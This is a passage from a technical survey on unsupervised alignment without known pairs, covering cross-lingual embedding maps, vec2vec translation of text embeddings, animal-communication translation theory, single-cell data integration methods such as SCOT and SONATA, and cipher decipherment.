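A Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words also gave 0%, so a shortage of text did not cause the failures. The last column shows that a usable map existed for Greek, Finnish and Estonian, but the method usually failed to find it. About one run in ten succeeded and did as well as on Turkish. A user would have to recognise the successful run, and Søgaard and colleagues don't report whether the internal score would have identified it.

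They next varied the texts, using parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents, and cut each collection to 1.1 million sentences. The cut alone lowered English–Spanish accuracy on Wikipedia from about 81% to 46.5%. When the English and Spanish texts came from different domains, accuracy was close to zero, although using identically spelled words still gave decent results in many of these combinations.

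The largest drop in accuracy, from 81.9% to 0.0%, came from a change that a user might not think about. Conneau and colleagues had computed all their embeddings with one algorithm, which predicts the surrounding words from each word. Søgaard and colleagues kept it for English, but for Spanish they used a closely related algorithm that predicts each word from its surroundings. The new Spanish embedding was comparable in quality to the old one, judging by tests of word similarity within Spanish.

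It would help to know in advance which language pairs will fail. Søgaard and colleagues linked each word to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting networks by summing the squared differences between their eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a network's overall shape. Across the eight pairs, this measure correlated with accuracy at about 0.89. But they computed it on samples of words and their known translations from the test dictionaries, so it can't be computed this way without a dictionary.

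Methods for translating whole sentences without parallel text also require choosing between runs. Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, train several models that learn from one another's combined output, then keep the one with the best validation performance. If validation compares the output with human translations, it requires some parallel text, which these methods are supposed to do without.

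### Flaws in the withheld dictionaries

A dictionary is a less reliable answer key than the exact record designers have when they scramble a model, because a word can have many acceptable translations. Conneau and colleagues automatically generated dictionaries for 110 language pairs, and many later teams used them. Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard checked the test sets for German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi by hand in *Lost in Evaluation* (2019).

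About a quarter of the entries were proper nouns, which have no meaning to translate. How well a method matches them depends heavily on the texts used to train the embeddings. The German and Danish tests shared 279 names, and the same method got 89% of them right for German and 51% for Danish. The researchers suspected that the German Wikipedia shares more content with the English one than the Danish Wikipedia does. When they tested this with German and English embeddings from less similar collections, accuracy on names fell from 83.0% to 37.6%, while accuracy on common nouns fell only from 69.0% to 64.0%. Removing the names from the tests increased the margin between the top two systems from 3.4% to 17.2%.

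Missing translations distorted the comparison in the other direction. On 1,125 English–Bulgarian entries, one system (A) was scored right on 125 words that another (B) missed, and B was scored right on 50 that A missed, which put A ahead by 6.7%. But for 73% of the 125 words, B had given a valid answer that the dictionary lacked, such as "the joke" for "joke" or a synonym for "bench". Half of A's 50 supposed errors were also valid. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues put the corrected margin at 0.1%. Their printed formula, (27% × 125 − 50% × 50) / 1,125, gives 0.8%, but the two systems are nearly equal on either figure.

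Both systems had learned from known word pairs, so this isn't direct evidence about whether translation without a dictionary works. Missing translations make every method look worse than it is. They matter more to someone choosing a method for a new language from the ranking, since that choice may depend on which system prefers the word forms the dictionary happens to list.

### vec2vec

Text embeddings represent a whole sentence or paragraph as one vector. Companies store them in databases for search, and each embedding model has its own coordinates. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered a thief who steals such a database but can't run the model that made it. If the thief could translate the vectors into the coordinates of a familiar model, existing tools might recover some of the texts. Benchmark designers can test the translation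 without the flaws of a dictionary, because they can run any text through both models to get an exact answer key.

Their method, vec2vec, gives each model an input adapter A and an output adapter B, with a shared network T between them. The translation from model 1 to model 2 is

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

which means applying A₁, then T, then B₂. Discriminators push the translated vectors to resemble real ones, both in the shared space and in the output. Three further terms penalise the network in training if a vector changes when it passes through the shared space and back, if it changes when translated to the other model and back, or if translation alters the similarity between two vectors. The third term excludes maps that distort distances but, like CycleGAN's round trips, it can't rule out a symmetry of the cloud.

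Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on question-and-answer texts drawn largely from Wikipedia, with a different million passages for each model. They checked whether a translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any other candidate. Five text models give 20 directions of translation. Six of these connect models built on the same base network, BERT, and in those six most vectors match even without translation.

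| Test texts | Different base: vec2vec | Different base: no translation | Same base: vec2vec | Same base: no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 82–100% | 0% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% | 0% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% | 0% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

The first column is impressive because each vector had 8,192 candidates, or 800 for the tweets. On medical records, the method kept some information. It rarely found the exact match but usually ranked it well above chance. When the models shared a base, leaving the records untranslated worked at least as well. Results with CLIP, a model trained on images and text, ranged from 0% to 72%.

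In the same tests, the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its true counterpart barely changed when matching failed. For translation from the model GTR to the model E5, it was 0.83 on familiar texts and 0.82 on medical records, while exact matches fell from 84% to 1%. Text vectors from one model tend to point in a common direction, so a wrong vector can still be very similar to the right one. A user who judged a map by cosine similarity could miss a nearly complete loss of accuracy.

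### Failed runs and simpler methods

Training was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec 15 times on a pair of related models and 15 times on an unrelated pair. Fourteen of the related runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed, but only three of the unrelated runs did. For the main results, they kept the best of several runs. The scores therefore show what vec2vec can achieve when someone can identify a good run, which the thief may be unable to do with no known pairs.

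In these experiments, both models' training texts came from one data set, but a thief would have to train on the stolen vectors and whatever texts were available. The tests on tweets and medical records applied a finished map to new texts, so they don't show whether a method can learn a map when the two sides contain different kinds of text. Differences of that kind ruined the English–Spanish results.

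*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the competing networks with a method close to the older word translators. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and matches clusters across models by how similar each is to the others in its own model. After repeating this 30 times, it uses the matched clusters as landmarks to pair individual vectors, then alternates between computing the Procrustes solution and re-pairing the vectors. A run takes under ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. The method finds 96–100% of exact matches using a linear map that nearly preserves distances, which is good evidence that these five models arrange texts in much the same way.

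For one pair of models, GTR and GTE, Dar found that 20 clusters often led to a worse solution and used 30 instead. Failed runs still got about 90% of matches right. But Dar describes the failures by their accuracy, which a user can't measure without knowing the correct matches, so they would not know this pair needed a different setting.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) retested both methods on ten directions and averaged the results over several random seeds. Its score is the share of candidates closer to the translated vector than the true match is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The original vec2vec scored at or near 0.5 on five directions, and its best score was 0.14. Averaging over seeds instead of keeping the best run probably explains part of the difference from vec2vec's published scores. Dar's method scored 0.0000 on eight directions, but from GTR to GTE the average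 rank of the true match was 20.6, with a standard deviation of 36.5 across seeds. The paper's own method did better there, with an average rank of 1.1. The paper also notes that without known pairs, there is no signal for choosing the good run.

### Do all models share one geometry?

The vec2vec method is based on the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for models of the same kind, that one can learn to translate between their representations without any paired examples. If this were true in general, it would provide the missing reason to expect that methods that succeed on five known models will also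 work on new ones.

Most of the recent dispute concerns images and text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reproduced the finding that similarity scores rise with model size, then corrected those scores. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that the correction compares them with scores for randomly paired inputs, which serve as a negative control. After the correction, little evidence remained that the models' overall arrangements converge, though the models still largely agreed about which items are close neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that this agreement about neighbours also falls as the data set grows. Image and text models agree on broad categories but much less on the order of items within a category. The paper also questions whether a one-to-one match exists, since a caption can fit many images and an image can fit many captions.

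Fine distinctions are also hard to match for a statistical reason. In *Exact Permutation Recovery Under Unknown Scalar Affine Transformation*, Galstyan, Karagulyan and Minasyan (2026) studied two noisy sets of points that differ by an unknown scale and shift, but no rotation. They guarantee a perfect match only when the closest two points are far enough apart relative to the noise, and the required distance grows with the number of points.

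*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) reported that the link between capability and agreement does hold for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Agreement between image and text models was still well below agreement between two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) showed that correcting for noise in the captions changes which models appear to agree best.

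The case is stronger between text models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) used known pairs from Wikipedia and film reviews to fit linear maps with a shift between five such models. The maps kept most of their classification accuracy on unrelated tasks. Classification is easier than finding an exact match, but the result suggests that a single map can serve many kinds of text. It also suggests that the main difficulty for vec2vec is finding that map without known pairs.

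### Animal communication

Whale calls have no dictionary that a benchmark could withhold. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether translating them could work in principle. They imagine a mermaid fluent in English and the whales' language, and define a translation as correct if it agrees with hers. Where English has no words for a topic, she might say "(something about echolocation)".

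Their method considers a family of possible translators f_θ. It also needs a *prior* ρ, which gives the plausibility of any English text as a translation of an animal's message and could come from a language model. Given recorded messages x₁, …, x_m, it picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall:

θ̂ = argmin Σᵢ log( 1 / ρ(f_θ(xᵢ)) )

A wrong translator might turn "reef" into "ocean basin" and still produce a sensible sentence. But eventually it would produce a sentence that puts many sea turtles in the basin, which is implausible because turtles don't live that deep. The hope is that, with enough messages, every seriously wrong translator will produce something absurd.

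Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simplified kinds of language. In the first, each sentence states a link between two concepts, such as which animal eats which. English has n concepts, the animals have r of them, and any two concepts are linked with probability p. The agreement α is 1 if both languages contain the same links between the shared concepts, and 0 if the links are unrelated. With 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most of the order of

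log n / (α² p r) + (1/α) √( r log n / m )

More recordings reduce only the second term. The first term is smaller when the animals have more concepts and more links between those concepts, so a richer language is easier to translate.

The second kind of language has no structure at all. The two languages share only "common nonsense", a random fraction α of texts that neither would contain, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is then at most of the order of

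log |Θ| / ( α · min(m, |T|) )

where |Θ| is the number of possible translators and |T| the number of texts in the animals' language. A nearly matching lower bound shows that this can't be improved much in general.

These theorems show that translation without parallel text can work in principle, which was far from obvious. They are less useful as a guide to any actual animal. Assuming perfect agreement, half of all concepts linked and unlimited recordings, the formal version of the first theorem guarantees an error below 10%, with 99% probability, only if the animals have at least about 56,000 concepts. The constants in such bounds are usually pessimistic. The simulations used 9 concepts in one language and 10 in the other, so few that the formal bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, but accuracy still rose with the number of concepts. However, the simulations generated their languages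 with the same random process that the theorems assume, so they could not test whether that process resembles a real language.

The theorems assume that the correct translator is among the candidates, that it never gives two messages the same translation, and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. They also assume that the network's links, or which texts are nonsense, are random, which breaks the symmetries. Real networks, such as the power grid, can have many symmetries. If whales had two words for prey that they hunt in the same way and in the same places, no number of recordings would show which word meant which prey.

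Goldwasser and colleagues also consider how anyone would recognise a successful translation. Millions of fluent and consistent translations would be a good sign, but the method already selects for plausible output, so this evidence largely repeats the method's internal score. They acknowledge that two beings could communicate through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

Later researchers have mostly built cases with a known answer. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) used languages that artificial agents develop among themselves. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) used invented vocabularies in simulated worlds to study the "kangaroo effect", in which a learner attaches a word to the wrong thing and the error goes undetected. It is named after an apocryphal story about explorers who asked what an animal was called and misunderstood the reply.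 When the learner could choose its own questions, such errors disappeared in all 50 simulated worlds. Asking questions breaks symmetries as shared actions did for LUMOS, but it requires an informant who can answer, so it can't be used with recordings of whales.

The amount of data is another obstacle. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026) analysed 1,952 sperm whale codas, short patterned series of clicks, from 63 public recordings, and *Music of the Deep* (2026) studied the same number. Even with 10,000 vectors from one of the two models, vec2vec found only 1% of exact matches. *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences* (2026) examines the more basic question of whether anyone can evaluate an analysis of how chimpanzees and gelada monkeys combine signals when no correct analysis is available.

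In *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026), working out what codas encode is still a goal. The paper's method processes the clicks' rhythm and sound frequencies separately, partly to learn which features distinguish one whale from another. Researchers can check the answer when they know which whale was calling.

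## Matching cells measured by different instruments

The vec2vec experiments had an exact answer key because any text can be run through two embedding models. Biologists can rarely measure the same cell with two instruments, because many instruments that record what goes on inside a single cell destroy it. Measuring a tissue in two ways therefore usually produces two data sets from different cells. To combine them, a program has to match cells in one data set with cells in the same state in the other. Biologists call this *diagonal integration* when the data sets share neither cells nor features.

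The measurements include gene expression (how much RNA a cell makes from each gene), chromatin accessibility (which stretches of its DNA are open to other molecules) and DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA). A good match lets a researcher see which stretches of DNA are open in cells where a gene is active. Xu and McCord (2022) warn in *Diagonal integration of multimodal single-cell data* that a bad match may lead the researcher to link signals from different cell types.

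### Pairings from joint assays

A joint assay measures two properties in the same cell. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Embedding Multiple Single-Cell Omics Measurements*, explain that such assays are difficult, handle fewer cells, and are impossible in principle for some pairs of properties. For example, the standard tests of DNA accessibility and DNA folding both cut the DNA, so a cell can go through only one of them.

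When an assay takes two kinds of measurement from the same cell, biologists can make a benchmark by hiding which measurements belong together. Liu's group did this with 61 cells for which another team had measured both gene expression and methylation. Their program, MMD-MA, places the two data sets in a common space so that they overlap, while keeping the distortion within each small. Before alignment, an average of 49% of cells lay closer to a given cell than its true match did. Afterwards 2.4% did, which is one or two cells out of 61. Liu and colleagues ran the program from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the best internal score, which didn't depend on the pairings.

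A joint assay makes matching easier because both data sets contain the same cells, so every cell has an exact partner and every cell type is equally common on both sides. Separate samples guarantee neither. In *Single-cell landscape of nuclear configuration and gene expression during stem cell differentiation* (2021), researchers applied MMD-MA to separate measurements of gene expression, accessibility and DNA folding in stem cells. Nobody could have checked the match between accessibility and folding against true pairings, but the researchers had sampled the cells at five time points. This offers a partial check, because a correct alignment should mostly place cells from the same time point together.

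### How SCOT aligns two data sets

*SCOT* (Demetci, Santorella and colleagues, 2022), short for "single-cell alignment with optimal transport", matches cells by comparing distances within each data set. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Like the method for imitating an expert with a different body, SCOT uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. SCOT has four steps.

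1. In each data set separately, link every cell to the k cells whose measurements correlate best with its own.
2. Count the links on the shortest path between each pair of cells, and divide by the largest count in the data set. The result is the distance between the two cells.
3. Find the table of matching strengths, Γ, that best preserves these distances.
4. Move each cell of data set X to the average position of its matches in data set Y, weighted by Γ.

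Step 3 minimises the same sum of squared differences between distances as the imitation method, minus ε H(Γ), where H(Γ) is the entropy of the table. A larger ε spreads each cell's match over more partners. Every cell has the same total weight, so SCOT has to match all of them, including any that have no counterpart.

SCOT relies on the assumption that cells close together in one kind of measurement are also close together in the other. It does not compare genes with stretches of DNA at any step.

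### Five cells on a line

Liu and colleagues introduced the score that most later work uses, the *fraction of samples closer than the true match*, or FOSCTTM. For each cell in one data set, this is the fraction of cells in the other that lie closer to it than its true match. The score is the average of these fractions over all cells in both data sets, where 0 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The retest of vec2vec used the same kind of score.

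Suppose five cells lie evenly spaced on a line in both data sets, and a program lays one line over the other in reverse. Every cell sits exactly on top of a cell from the other data set. Reversing a line doesn't change the distances between its cells, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero, as it would be for the correct alignment.

| Cell | Its position | Position of its true match | Cells closer than the true match |
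|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 14 out of a possible 25, or 0.56, so the perfect overlay scores about as badly as random placement in a large data set. The denominator matters in an example this small. *An interpretable Graph-Regularized Optimal Transport Framework for Diagonal Single-Cell Integrative Analysis* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of other cells, here four, which would give 0.70. With hundreds of cells the two versions agree, and a reversed line scores about 0.67, worse than chance, because cells near the ends are far from their true matches.

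Individual cells can be far from their true matches even when the score is low. SCOT's best score on SNARE-seq data from 1,047 cells in four human cell lines was 0.150, meaning that on average about 157 cells were closer to a given cell than its true match was. But when Demetci and colleagues used the aligned data to predict each cell's line from its five nearest neighbours in the other data set, they got 98.2% right. SCOT had matched the cell lines well without matching the individual cells. That is enough for carrying over cell types, but not for finding out which DNA was open in a particular cell.

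### Overlays that match the wrong cells

Xu and McCord tested six methods, including MMD-MA, UnionCom and SCOT, on data for which the correct matching was known. They split the genes in expression measurements of mouse cortex cells into two groups, as if two instruments had each measured half of them, and varied this construction to make five scenarios. All six methods could overlay the two halves without a noticeable gap, but each matched the wrong cell types in at least one scenario. Xu and McCord point out that a wrong alignment can still be mathematically optimal, which is all an algorithm can check.

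These failures occurred even though both halves came from the same cells and instrument, and should have distinguished the seven cell types about equally well. Two different instruments may not distinguish cell types equally well. But Xu and McCord designed the scenarios to expose a weakness, so the number of failures doesn't show how often the methods fail on ordinary data.

In *Securing diagonal integration of multimodal single-cell data against ambiguous mapping*, Zhou, Cao and Lu (2025) ran MMD-MA, UnionCom, Pamona and two versions of SCOT on four simulated and three real data sets, trying each method with a range of its recommended settings. One simulated set was a hook whose cells thin out towards one end, so it has only one correct alignment. The other three simulated sets had two, three or four branches of similar shape, like a tissue whose cells develop in several directions. Wrong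 alignments outnumbered right ones on these branched sets.

Symmetry accounts for much of this. If two, three or four branches were exactly alike, a program could exchange them in 2, 6 or 24 ways without changing any distance, so a random choice would be right 1 time in 2, 6 or 24. The cell cycle is worse because its stages form a circle, which a program can rotate by any amount.

The real data sets came from joint assays, so Zhou and colleagues could check the alignments against the true pairings.

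| Data set | Arrangement of the cells | Typical wrong alignment | UnionCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| scGEM (177 cells) | A path from skin cells to stem cells | The path reversed | Sometimes wrong |
| SNARE-seq (1,047 cells) | Clusters from four cell lines | Clusters exchanged | Always failed |
| sc-NMT (612 and 709 cells) | A loop through three stages of mouse development | Two parts of the loop each reversed | Always succeeded |

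UnionCom's results show how little a single benchmark can certify. The method succeeded on sc-NMT at every setting but failed on SNARE-seq at every setting. A biologist who had tried it only on sc-NMT could reasonably have expected it to work on SNARE-seq. Getting the same answer with different settings was no evidence that the answer was right. Zhou and colleagues distinguish outright failures, which a user may recognise from a plot, from the wrong alignments in the table's third column, which look like successes. They consider the wrong alignments more harmful.

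A reversal may also have occurred in a comparison of 12 methods by Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Benchmarking multi-omics integration algorithms across single-cell RNA and ATAC data*, which included 1,469 mouse brain cells that lie along a single path of development. MMD-MA did well overall on four measures of how thoroughly the two kinds of data mixed, but its correlation scores for the order of cells along the path were negative, as they would be if it had aligned the two paths in opposite directions. Xiao and colleagues left the negative scores out of their chart. MMD-MA did not score well on the one mixing measure that uses the true pairings. A user with separate samples could not compute that measure, and thorough mixing alone does not rule out a reversal.

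### Aligning a data set with itself

Zhou and colleagues developed SONATA, a program that warns users when an alignment may have equally good alternatives. It aligns a data set with copies of itself that have added random noise and use different numbers of neighbours in the graph. It ignores each cell's match with itself.

In a data set without near-symmetries, the remaining matching strength should go mostly to a cell's neighbours and fall with distance. SONATA fits a curve to this decline and flags pairs of cells whose match is significantly stronger than the curve predicts at their distance. It then groups the flagged cells and swaps the groups to construct alternative alignments. In the line of five cells, it should flag the two end cells, because reversing the line swaps them.

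This test doesn't require knowing the correct correspondence, so a biologist can run it on the data they want to align. Counting a network's symmetries doesn't require it either, but SONATA is also meant to detect near-symmetries. On SNARE-seq, it found that two of the cell lines, BJ and K562, could be confused with each other in the accessibility data, and that a third, GM12878, could be confused with those two together in the expression data. These were the two kinds of error the alignment methods had made.

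SONATA can flag an alignment that is correct. It flagged ambiguities in sc-NMT, which UnionCom always aligned correctly. It also doesn't identify which alternative is right. Zhou and colleagues report that its best alternative was significantly better than the original alignment for all the methods, but they used the hidden pairings to determine which alternative was best. A user without those pairings gets a list of alternatives but can't score them this way, and has to choose using other biological evidence. A short list is still useful if one further experiment can settle the choice.

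SONATA examines one data set at a time, so it can give a clean result even when the two data sets have different shapes or contain different types of cell.

In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) explain why it is right to test for symmetries. For two models that represent the same kind of data, each in its own coordinates, they proved that the map between the models is identifiable if and only if no symmetry preserves both the distances between data points and how common each kind of point is. They also showed that exact symmetries are the exception. If data cover a sphere evenly, any rotation is a symmetry, but adding three concentrations of data, of different sizes and in suitable places, rules out every rotation and reflection.

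This result is less reassuring for a biologist with a few hundred noisy cells, because the concentrations that break a symmetry can be arbitrarily small, and a small one may not show up in a sample. The theorem also requires both models to assign the same distance to each pair of data points. Syrota and colleagues obtained such a distance from the data that both models describe, and used it to align single-cell models trained on different cells. Two instruments that measure different properties do not provide such common data. A change that barely alters a cell's gene expression may greatly alter its methylation, and then even the correct map would not preserve distances.

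### Settings chosen with the answer key

Alignment programs have settings that users must choose, such as k and ε in SCOT. For their main results, Demetci and colleagues tried many combinations for each method and kept the one with the best FOSCTTM, which can only be calculated from the true pairings. They then repeated the tests, choosing the settings without the pairings. SCOT had a self-tuning rule for this, which first sets k to 50, or to a fifth of the number of cells if that is smaller, and tries different values of ε. It keeps the ε that gives the lowest Gromov–Wasserstein distance, varies k in the same way, and finishes with a finer search around both values. The other two methods had no such rule, so the researchers ran them with default settings or, for MMD-MA, the middle of the recommended ranges.

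| Method | Settings | scGEM: FOSCTTM | scGEM: cell types right | SNARE-seq: FOSCTTM | SNARE-seq: cell types right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | Chosen with pairings | 0.192 | 57.6% | 0.150 | 98.2% |
| SCOT | Self-tuned | 0.209 | 58.2% | 0.218 | 70.1% |
| MMD-MA | Chosen with pairings | 0.201 | 58.8% | 0.150 | 94.2% |
| MMD-MA | Middle of range | 0.437 | 23.7% | 0.473 | 41.2% |
| UnionCom | Chosen with pairings | 0.209 | 58.2% | 0.265 | 42.3% |
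| UnionCom | Default | 0.691 | 10.7% | 0.510 | 28.8% |

With the pairings, the three methods are nearly equal on scGEM. Without them, MMD-MA falls close to chance on both data sets, and UnionCom does worse than chance on scGEM. UnionCom's score of 0.691 is close to the 0.67 that a reversed line would score, and scGEM is the data set whose cells form a path, so UnionCom may well have aligned the path backwards. Liu and colleagues had found that MMD-MA's settings had almost no effect on its performance, but they had varied the settings around values that already worked on their own data.

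SCOT's rule is clearly better than relying on default settings. Demetci and colleagues describe its results on real data as "only marginally worse" than those from settings chosen with pairings, which is fair for scGEM. On SNARE-seq, however, using the rule raises the share of cells matched to the wrong type from about 2% to 30%. The published 98.2% accuracy is therefore too optimistic a guide to how SCOT would perform on a biologist's new data set.

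The evidence for the rule also comes from data with known pairings. Demetci and colleagues adopted it because low Gromov–Wasserstein distances tended to accompany good alignments in their tests, though the lowest distance did not always give the best alignment. The rule cannot detect a reversed alignment under any settings, because the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the same in both directions.

Researchers also use cell-type labels, which are easier to obtain than pairings, to choose settings. Wang and colleagues compared this with choosing the settings that give the best internal score. On simulated data, SCOT and their own method, GROTIA, remained fairly stable without labels, while each of the other four methods lost accuracy on at least one data set. Using labels is legitimate when a biologist can identify cell types separately in each data set. But part of the correspondence is then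 already known, so the result shows little about what the program could do without labels.

For users of *SCOT+*, a newer package that includes SCOT and several related methods, Baker, Pham and colleagues (2026) recommend adjusting ε until the table of matches has a reasonable density, neither giving each cell a single partner nor spreading it over the whole of the other data set. This requires no pairings or labels and prevents some useless results, but a reversed alignment can have the same density as the correct one. With the package's version of SCOT, they reached a FOSCTTM of 0.12 on 2,407 blood cells, using the pairings only to calculate the score. At that score, an average of almost 300 cells are still closer than the true match.

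### A few shared cells or features

Xu and McCord recommend giving the program some prior knowledge, such as a small number of cells from a joint assay, which serve as known matches. When they gave Pamona such cells, it matched the cell types correctly in four of their five scenarios.

A few known matches can be enough because they only have to rule out the alternatives. In the line of five cells, one known pair settles the direction unless it involves the middle cell, which has the same partner either way. Four branches of the same shape require known pairs on three. A biologist therefore needs to know which alternatives are possible before deciding which cells to pair, and SONATA's groups could help.

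Known matches help prevent misalignment only for the cell types they include. Xu and McCord found that a program could misalign types that were missing from the shared cells, and they suggest testing whether methods wrongly assign such cells to one of the included types. Some properties, such as accessibility and folding, can't be measured together by any instrument, so joint assays can't supply matches for them.

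The other source of prior knowledge is a list of related features, for example which stretches of DNA lie near which genes. GLUE, a method that uses such a list, scored best on most measures in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. On the data where cells follow a path of development, only GLUE and MultiVI, a method designed to learn from jointly measured cells, placed cells close to their true partners. This supports adding prior knowledge as a remedy, although the methods also differ in other ways. Where the original papers gave no instructions on preparing the data, Xiao and colleagues tried several options and kept the best result, so some methods' scores may be slightly too high.

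Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, showed how features can break ties between alignments that preserve distances equally well. Their method matches cells and features at the same time, and adds a penalty when a cell's value for a feature differs from the corresponding value in its partner. They illustrated it by matching handwritten digits from two collections. When the program used only distances, it confused 6 with 2, apparently because some examples are close to mirror images of each other. Matching the pixels as well reduced these errors, since the lower halves of the two digits don't correspond. A user who knows that certain features are related can also make the program favour those matches.

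In Baker and colleagues' tests, this kind of help was useful but limited. They matched brain cells from a lizard and a mouse, using 10,816 pairs of genes that the two species inherited from a common ancestor. The share of mouse cell types matched mainly to the right lizard type rose from 57.14% to 71.43%. Those percentages equal four-sevenths and five-sevenths, so the improvement may be a single cell type.

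They also tested a method of this kind on joint measurements of RNA and surface proteins, without telling it which features were related. Most features in ordinary data have no single counterpart, but this test used only 25 genes and the 25 proteins known to go with them. The method placed 73% of the feature-matching weight on the right pairs, where random matching would place about 4%. When they removed five proteins, so that some genes had no partner, the share fell to 52%, even though they used a version designed for unequal sets.

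Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) add that lists of related features are unreliable. A link between a stretch of DNA and a gene may hold in one tissue but not in another, yet many programs treat every link as certain. Their method, scCotag, gives less weight to links that the data do not support.

Li and colleagues also examined cells that have no counterpart, for which every match is wrong. Standard benchmarks largely ignore such cells, because scores like FOSCTTM are defined only for cells with a true match. To measure the harm from missing counterparts, the team took blood cells of 16 types from a joint assay and removed two, four or six types from each data set, choosing different types for each. They then compared the positions of the leftover cells with their positions when nothing was missing.

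This comparison requires the complete data, so a biologist with separate samples can't make it. scCotag instead estimates how confidently it can match each cell, based on how close the cell is to cells in the other data set and how clearly it belongs to a group in its own data set. Li and colleagues found it much harder to recognise cells without a counterpart than cells that clearly had one. Their program therefore uses the confident matches as fixed points and tries to keep the remaining cells at their original distances from those points.

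## Deciphering scripts: from solved languages to unsolved ones

Deciphering a text means working out which letter, sound or word each sign stands for. Scholars have recovered this correspondence for several ancient scripts, including Egyptian hieroglyphs, Linear B (a script of Bronze Age Greece) and Ugaritic (the script of a Semitic language from ancient Syria). Researchers use these solved scripts to test decipherment programs. But an unread script may have no right match among the candidate languages, just as some cells have no counterpart, and it may not record a language at all.

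### How much text a solution needs

Some solutions can be trusted without an answer key. In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always the same one, and the list of replacements is the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in the 1940s how long a message must be before only the right key is likely to turn it into sensible text. This length is the *unicity distance*:

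U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the size of the key in bits. If all keys are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. D is the redundancy of the language, the difference between how much information a letter could carry and how much it does.

English has 26 letters, which allow about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, or 88 bits. A letter picked at random would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.5, so about 3.2 bits per letter are redundant. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters.

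The formula comes from counting wrong keys. A random string of n letters has a chance of about 1 in 2^(3.2n) of being sensible English, so about 2^(88 − 3.2n) wrong keys should produce sensible text. For a 20-letter message, that is about 17 million keys, though many differ only in letters the message lacks. For a 40-letter message, the chance that even one wrong key produces sensible text is about one in a trillion.

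The solution to a long message in a simple cipher can therefore be checked against the message itself. Researchers broke the Copiale cipher, an eighteenth-century text, in 2011 with a mixture of hand and computer methods, after a program had picked out German from more than 40 candidate languages. Anyone can apply the key and read the German, so the program's reliability on other ciphers doesn't matter. Bored Panda's *After Remaining Undeciphered For Over 200 Years, A Letter From Napoleon* reports that AI has cracked the letter, and the same check would settle any doubt about that. A working key would be better evidence than fluent prose, since a language model can write a letter in Napoleon's style without deciphering anything.

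Free choices in reading a script increase the amount of text needed to identify the right reading, some far more than others. Choosing the language from 380 candidates adds less than 9 bits to the key, so the solver needs only three more letters of text. But if the solver may rearrange the letters of each word, there is a new choice at every word. Five different letters have 120 possible orders, which adds 6.9 bits per word, or 1.4 bits per letter. This cuts the usable redundancy from 3.2 bits per letter to 1.8 and raises the unicity distance from 28 letters to nearly 50. If the solver may then choose among four values for a sign every time it occurs, that adds another 2 bits per letter, which is more than the remaining redundancy, so no amount of text will single out the right reading.

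### From Gothic to Iberian

Ancient languages often survive in only a few thousand words, too few for the methods that match modern languages by their embeddings. Decipherment programs compensate by using knowledge of how languages change. In 2019 Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay presented one that matched Ugaritic with Hebrew, and Linear B with Ancient Greek, without any paired examples. Its users had to specify which known language was related to the lost one and where each word ended. For many unread scripts neither is known, so *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that can work without either.

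The program receives inscriptions in the lost language and a list of word stems in a known one. It looks for stretches of text that match a stem, either because the two words share an origin or because one language borrowed from the other. Four assumptions about sound change guide it:

- Sounds turn into similar sounds. A [b] and a [p] are close, but a [k] is unlikely to become an [m].
- Languages rarely lose a sound altogether, so each lost letter should correspond to one known sound.
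- Sounds keep their order within a word, although some may drop out and others may appear.
- Change is regular, so a related language should account for a reasonable share of the text.

To apply the first assumption, the program describes every known sound by phonetic features, such as whether the lips make it, and turns those features into a vector. The probability that known sound i appears as lost letter j is then proportional to

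exp( E(i) · E(j) / T )

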